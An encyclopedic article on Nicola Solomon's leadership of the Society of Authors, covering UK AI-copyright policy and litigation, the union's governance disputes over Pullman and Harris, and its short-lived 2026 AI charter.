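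Some AI developers disliked the proposal for the opposite reason, telling the government that so many people would use an easy opt-out that the exception would have little effect. Only 3% of respondents to the consultation supported an exception with an opt-out, while 81% wanted stronger copyright. Many of the 11,520 responses used template letters, so the percentages mainly reflect how well creators had organised. The developers' objections are more revealing because they came from companies the exception was meant to help.

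Solomon did not rule out every opt-out, but she listed the minimum safeguards needed before one "could even be considered", beginning with what she called the "transparency triangle". Anyone using a work would have to disclose how they used it and what they earned, pay the creator equitably, and let rights revert if they were not exploiting them. She also wanted effective enforcement and a "touch once only" opt-out, which presumably meant that an author could refuse once and every company would have to respect that refusal for every copy.

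She took the triangle from the EU's Copyright Directive, which is an awkward model for AI. The directive's rules on reports, pay and reversion apply to businesses that have acquired rights from an author, such as publishers. An AI company relying on a copyright exception has no contract with the author and no rights to give back. The EU's opt-out exception also comes from this directive.

Parliament would therefore have to write new rules to put her safeguards into effect. If those rules made AI companies pay for every use, the result would look more like a compulsory licence than an exception. An Indian government department proposed a similar scheme in December 2025. Developers there could train on any work they had lawful access to, and authors would have no right to refuse. The developers would have to pay for a blanket licence, and the money would go to authors and other rights holders.

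### Who owns the AI rights in a book?

Solomon's advice to publishers came from her early days at the SoA, when e-books were becoming popular. The SoA found that most authors' contracts did not grant e-book rights, so a publisher that wanted to sell an e-book had to ask the author for them. She thought publishers should treat AI training the same way and work out fair licences with authors and their representatives.

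A useful American precedent is the 2001 case in which Random House failed to get an injunction against Rosetta Books, which was selling e-books of novels by Kurt Vonnegut and others. The authors had given Random House the right to publish their work "in book form", and the court thought this probably did not include e-books.

The comparison works well for a novelist who licensed a hardback and a paperback in 1995. If she assigned her copyright, however, the publisher probably owns the AI rights too, and a licence for all media, including those not yet invented, might also cover them. Solomon accepted that contracts are "incredibly variable", and her rule is best understood as a starting point for negotiation.

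Authors owned their e-book rights, but this did not make them rich. When publishers asked for the rights, most authors agreed to a 25% share, which the SoA later campaigned to raise. AI licences could also pay authors little. The Independent Publishers Guild told the government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it, so licensing is possible under existing law. But the CRA said that few deals had benefited individual creators and that any payments would be very small.

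### Courts and Parliament since 2025

The first UK judgment on AI training, in November 2025, left Solomon's main legal claim undecided. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that Getty withdrew a key part of its case during the trial for lack of evidence about the training. If a company with Getty's money lacked that evidence, Solomon was surely right that an individual would struggle. Getty still claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy" imported into the UK. The judge rejected this because the model had never stored the pictures, according to Hogan Lovells' *United Kingdom*. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A Munich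 court has been much more favourable to creators. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes its ruling against the music generator Suno. The court ruled on training done in the US, considered American fair use law and still found infringement. It also held that the model did contain copies of the songs.

Disagreement over AI and copyright delayed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as the bill went back and forth between the two Houses. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) describes the compromise, which required the government to publish an impact assessment and a report by 18 March 2026. Twelve days before the deadline, the Lords committee told ministers to rule out an opt-out exception and to require transparency by law. It blamed the threat to creators on unlicensed use and secrecy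 rather than outdated copyright law, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). The committee's position is almost exactly the same as Solomon's. The government then announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option. But it promised only to develop best practice on transparency, and it declined to change copyright law for models trained abroad, partly because some companies might withdraw them from the UK.

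By late 2026 creators had kept the copyright law they wanted but had no new way to enforce it against AI companies. Phelan petitioned Parliament, in *Protect creators' rights*, to require developers by law to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government replied in August that it was still considering what role transparency could play. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who had chaired Solomon's Commons hearing, wrote to the creative industries minister (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She asked which department was now in charge of AI and copyright, and when the government would start its consultation on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or face. Ministers had scheduled the consultation for the summer. Solomon had asked Dinenage's committee for action against deepfakes three years earlier.

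## Running the Society of Authors and handing it over

Solomon argued in public for fair contracts and AI licensing, but she had no vote on the SoA's policies. Under the rule book of the Society of Authors (2022), the management committee runs the organisation and appoints the chief executive, who may speak at its meetings but cannot join it. She could advise the committee and ran the staff who carried out its decisions.

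The committee has eight to fourteen authors, who serve three-year terms and are unpaid unless the members vote to pay them. It can mark its preferred candidates on the ballot paper, which gives it some influence over who joins. It also chooses its own chair and can remove them at any time.

Ordinary members have more power than most of them probably realise. Ten members can put a resolution to a general meeting, and 35 can force the committee to call one. Nominees hold the SoA's 72 shares and must vote as the members decide, so a simple majority of voting members can order the committee to do something or to stop doing it.

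The honorary president is usually the best-known person in the SoA but has the least authority. Locus' *Pullman Steps Down as SoA President* quotes the SoA's description of the president as an ambassador who "comments on broad policy issues" but has no role in governance. The job is awkward because few people outside the SoA have heard of its management committee, and many will assume the president speaks for the whole organisation.

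### From 9,000 members to 12,400

The SoA had just under 9,000 members in 2011 and 12,400 when Solomon announced her retirement, an increase of about 38%. Almost all the growth came after the start of 2013, when it had 9,054 members. Growth had stopped by the time she left, since the SoA's *Member Statement 2024* gives a total of 12,390. The novelist Joanne Harris, who chaired the management committee, credited Solomon with modernising the SoA. She also said that falling incomes and other threats had made a union more essential than ever, which could explain some of the growth.

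The SoA also became more open to self-published authors. According to an old WritersServices directory entry, from when the SoA had about 7,000 members, applicants needed a published book or an offer from a publisher that the author was not subsidising. The current bye-laws admit "professional writers", which can include people who self-publish. Solomon told The Bookseller that self-publishing might suit some authors, but warned them to be wary of any company that charged them to publish. The SoA also took on staff in Scotland and Northern Ireland, whose governments make their own decisions about libraries and arts funding.

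Subscriptions brought in about two-thirds of the SoA's £1.68 million income in 2022, according to its *Member Statement 2022*. Some of the rest came from literary estates, of which the SoA managed 58 by 2023. Anderson points out that the Authors Guild in New York has to fund similar work in other ways. But estates lose value as copyrights expire. The books Virginia Woolf published in her lifetime came out of UK copyright at the end of 2011, and George Bernard Shaw's followed at the end of 2020, although US law protects some of their later work for longer.

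The SoA manages the Authors' Contingency Fund, a charity that gives hardship grants. Solomon led efforts to raise over £1 million for it during the pandemic, and by 2023 it was giving authors more than £300,000 a year. That year she told the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee that a typical grant was about £1,500. At that size, £300,000 pays for around 200 grants.

She also told the MPs that 70% of SoA members had received no Covid support. The government's main scheme for the self-employed excluded anyone who earned less than half their income from self-employment, and many authors have other jobs. Split equally among that 70%, £1 million would have been about £120 each, so the fund could help some authors in serious trouble but could not replace a government scheme.

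### Philip Pullman's resignation

Nearly all authors want better pay, so the SoA could campaign on fees and contracts without upsetting many members. It was much harder to know what to say when members attacked each other's books.

In August 2021 Kate Clanchy's *Some Kids I Taught and What They Taught Me*, a teacher's memoir that had won an Orwell Prize, came under heavy criticism online. Critics accused her of racial stereotyping and objected to how she portrayed some pupils, including Black and autistic children. Pullman, the SoA's president since 2013, defended the book as humane and warm. He also replied to a tweet he wrongly thought was about Clanchy, saying people who condemned a book without reading it would "find a comfortable home in Isis or the Taliban". Three of the book's critics, Monisha Rajesh, Chimene Suleyman and Sunny Singh, received racist abuse.

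Pullman deleted the tweet. On 10 August he apologised for causing harm and called the criticism of the book "reasonable and balanced". That day, Solomon and Harris emailed committee members and others who had been getting questions from authors. According to The Bookseller's *SoA distances itself from president Pullman over Clanchy comments*, they wrote that the SoA did not tell its members what they should or should not write, and that Pullman had spoken as an individual. They asked authors to be "mindful of privilege", condemned racist speech and promised private support to any author under attack. But they said the SoA did not usually comment publicly on individual cases of trolling.

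This satisfied neither side. Singh asked why nobody at the SoA except Harris had defended the critics, and why nobody had tried to restrain Pullman. New Statesman describes a letter in which 150 writers expressed outrage at people who had used their "power and influence" against them. Carmen Callil, who founded the publisher Virago, cancelled her membership for a different reason. The Bookseller's *Virago founder Callil cancels SoA membership over Clanchy response* quotes her asking why the union had not publicly supported both sides. Her criticism was fair, because the SoA could have issued a statement condemning the abuse and defending everyone's right to argue about a book. Much of the email would have served as that statement if Solomon and Harris had published it.

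Clanchy and her publisher parted company in January 2022, "by mutual consent". Pullman told the SoA in February that he would resign, according to the BBC's *Sir Philip Pullman resigns as Society of Authors president after book row*, and his letter became public in March. He wrote that people inside and outside the SoA had pressed him to retract his comments and apologise, and that he would not be free to express his own opinions while president. He accepted that the members decided policy through the committee, but said the constitution offered no easy way to settle disagreements.

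Solomon said she regretted that Pullman's personal views had come under so much scrutiny because of his post. She added in The Bookseller's *Pullman quits as Society of Authors president in wake of Clanchy criticism* that social media had changed how people communicate and that the SoA was reviewing its constitution, including the president's role. The writer Marina Warner left in solidarity with Pullman and said the SoA's recent responses had not been in writers' interests.

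The president did not make policy, as Solomon and Harris said. But the SoA had been glad when Pullman used the title in 2016, as he left the Oxford Literary Festival over unpaid speakers, so it could hardly expect the public to ignore it five years later.

Clanchy sent the SoA a 20-page complaint in August 2022, arguing that the SoA and Harris had taken her critics' side and had helped call for what amounted to a morality clause, a contract term that lets a publisher drop an author over their conduct. The SoA answered that it campaigned against such clauses. The 2021 email took no position on her book, so her complaint seems stronger against Harris, who had signed an open letter supporting the critics. Harris could reply that she had signed it as an individual, though Pullman had also defended himself that way.

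The SoA left the presidency vacant while it consulted members. Under the revised rules, it has a president only if the members want one, and since November 2023 they have been able to remove a president by a simple majority.

### The vote on Joanne Harris

Harris faced her own dispute in August 2022, after the stabbing of Salman Rushdie in New York State. J.K. Rowling tweeted her sympathy for him and received the reply "Don't worry, you are next." Harris then posted a Twitter poll about death threats to authors, which UnHerd (2022) and others called flippant. She deleted it and admitted she had got the tone wrong.

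The journalist Julie Bindel started an open letter calling for Harris to go. It said the SoA had failed to defend several authors who had received death threats, including Bindel and Clanchy. The Bookseller's *Harris faces member vote on Society of Authors role* reports that about 340 people signed it and about 640 signed a rival letter supporting Harris. Harris called the criticism a "stunt" by gender-critical people, who believe that biological sex should take priority over gender identity in law and policy. She said they were angry at her support for trans rights. The SoA said it had investigated claims that it failed gender-critical members and had found no basis for them, but the investigation was internal, and Pullman was calling for an external review of the SoA.

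Ten members proposed a resolution for the annual general meeting on 17 November, asking Harris to stand down because her "documented behaviour and comments" were incompatible with free expression and with the SoA's policy on dignity and respect. The same ten and two others proposed a second resolution, calling for a working group on free speech and the SoA's impartiality.

Juliet McKenna, a management committee member writing in a personal capacity, argued against both in *The UK Society of Authors AGM and issues arising*. She said the proposers offered no evidence, had bypassed the complaints procedure and had not stood in the recent committee elections. She added that a review would take staff time and money away from practical help for authors. Her point about elections is good, but one critic with a seat on a committee of up to fourteen could not have removed the chair alone.

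Harris wrote in *SOA AGM* that only a hundred or so members usually attended, but this time 571 joined online and others voted by proxy. One of the proposers told the meeting that Harris had contributed to "a culture of fear". Harris said she had faced a relentless campaign to intimidate her into validating gender-critical views, or to link her private opinions with her post. The Bookseller's *Bid to unseat SoA chair Joanne Harris fails after members vote* reports that members rejected the first resolution by 608 votes to 143 and the second by 593 to 161.

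The result was decisive among those who voted, but the 751 votes on Harris came from only about 6% of the membership. The disputes did not shrink the union, which had about 11,850 members when Pullman resigned in March and reported 12,203 in its statement for that year. Harris stayed in the post until 2024.

"We aren't a freedom of expression organisation," Solomon said in response to the second resolution, adding that this was the remit of English PEN and Index on Censorship. The SoA did protect free speech in many ways, but its main purpose was to support authors' careers. The proposers had described protecting free speech as a "stated aim" of the SoA. Its articles of association support Solomon's position, since they commit it to protecting authors' rights and interests and do not mention free speech. But the critics could reasonably say that free speech was part of those interests, because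 an author who cannot publish safely loses more than royalties.

After the vote, Bindel (2022) argued in *It’s time to replace the Society of Authors* that a union's most important job is to support its members against bullies. She thought the SoA should have pressed the authorities over the threat to Rowling, a member. Harris replied in *Leaving the Chair…* that free speech includes the freedom to criticise, and that members should take death threats to the police rather than to their union. A union can still condemn a threat even though the police are the right people to investigate it.

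Singh and Bindel were on opposite sides of these arguments, but both complained that the SoA had stayed quiet while its members were under attack. Solomon's rule of supporting members privately and saying little in public was at least even-handed. It would have been easier to defend if the president and the chair had not both been so outspoken online.

### Anna Ganley takes over

Solomon announced on 4 October 2023 that she would retire at the end of April 2024. She told The Bookseller she was glad of the greater emphasis on diversity in publishing but very concerned by the constant fall in ordinary authors' earnings. She also urged authors to talk to their publishers about the climate through the SoA's Tree to Me campaign. Her comment on earnings gives a fair idea of how hard the job was, because the union had grown by more than a third while its members' incomes fell.

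The management committee chose Anna Ganley to succeed Solomon. Ganley had joined the SoA in 2005 as maternity cover. She managed its office, events and website, then became head of staff and, in 2022, chief operating officer. She also set up a network for authors who were carers and coordinated another for authors with disabilities and chronic illnesses. Solomon told The Bookseller that when she first met Ganley, she thought it "a shame we can't clone her". Appointing an insider made a change of direction less likely, and Ganley spoke of continuing the SoA's existing work. Solomon received her OBE in the 2025 New Year Honours, eight months after she retired.

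Members were arguing again within days of her departure, and on 2 May 2024 they voted on three resolutions at a special meeting. They backed two by large majorities, one against the use of their work in AI training and one calling for the book industry to give up fossil fuel investment, according to The Bookseller's *Fossil Free Books responds to SoA vote on Gaza statement*. They rejected the third, which asked the SoA to support a permanent ceasefire in Gaza and condemn the targeting of Palestinian writers and journalists. Some members then left, according to Publishers Weekly's *Members Leave U.K.'s Society of Authors Over Gaza Resolution*.

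Fossil Free Books, the campaign group behind the fossil fuel resolution, accused the SoA of double standards because it had earlier expressed solidarity with Ukraine. That is a reasonable objection to the SoA's choice of causes. But this time the leadership could point to a decision made by a vote of the members, which Solomon and Harris could not do in August 2021.

### An AI charter that lasted a week

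In October 2026 the SoA, under Ganley, got into trouble for speaking publicly before consulting its members. On 14 October, Alice Davis (2026) announced in *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* that the SoA had drawn up an international charter with the Creators' Rights Alliance and writers' organisations in the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The novelists Kazuo Ishiguro and Tracy Chevalier supported it. Solomon had left the SoA two and a half years earlier.

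The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) was a voluntary code, with no compliance checks, for publishers, agents, prize bodies and similar organisations. Signatories promised to assess the risks of using generative AI, publish a policy on when they used it, and get consent before training a model on a creator's work. They also agreed to favour AI developers who license their training data, where a workable alternative existed. Alma Books was among the first seven to sign, but most of the others were authors' organisations.

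Many members were furious. The next day, Ganley apologised on the *CEO Blog* for failing to explain the charter's purpose (Ganley, 2026). She said the SoA still opposed generative AI, but publishers were already using it "in the shadows", and authors needed them to say where and how. She also wrote that "there can never be any truly ethical use of generative AI", even though she was defending a charter of ethical AI use.

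The novelist KJ Charles pointed to that contradiction in *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*. Charles complained that the authors' organisations appeared to have signed in their members' names without consulting them. Charles also argued that a publisher that uses AI to cut jobs already knows it is putting people out of work, and that the charter would give it an ethical badge without inspections or consequences.

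Ganley's case for disclosure is stronger than this suggests. An author can't object to a publisher's use of AI without knowing about it, and a published policy would give her something to quote if the publisher broke it. But the SoA could have asked for disclosure without calling the result ethical. The Society of Authors' *AI Charter feedback form* (2026) later listed removing the word "ethical" as one possible change.

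The committee probably had the power to sign without a vote, since the articles let it exercise all the SoA's powers. But members had voted in 2024 against the use of their work in AI training, and nobody had asked them whether to endorse rules for using AI. On 21 October, Davis (2026) announced in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* that the SoA would withdraw to allow time to listen to members. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* (2026) confirmed the withdrawal. The SoA put the next steps on the agenda for its annual general meeting on 19 November, but does not appear to have announced any decision by early December.
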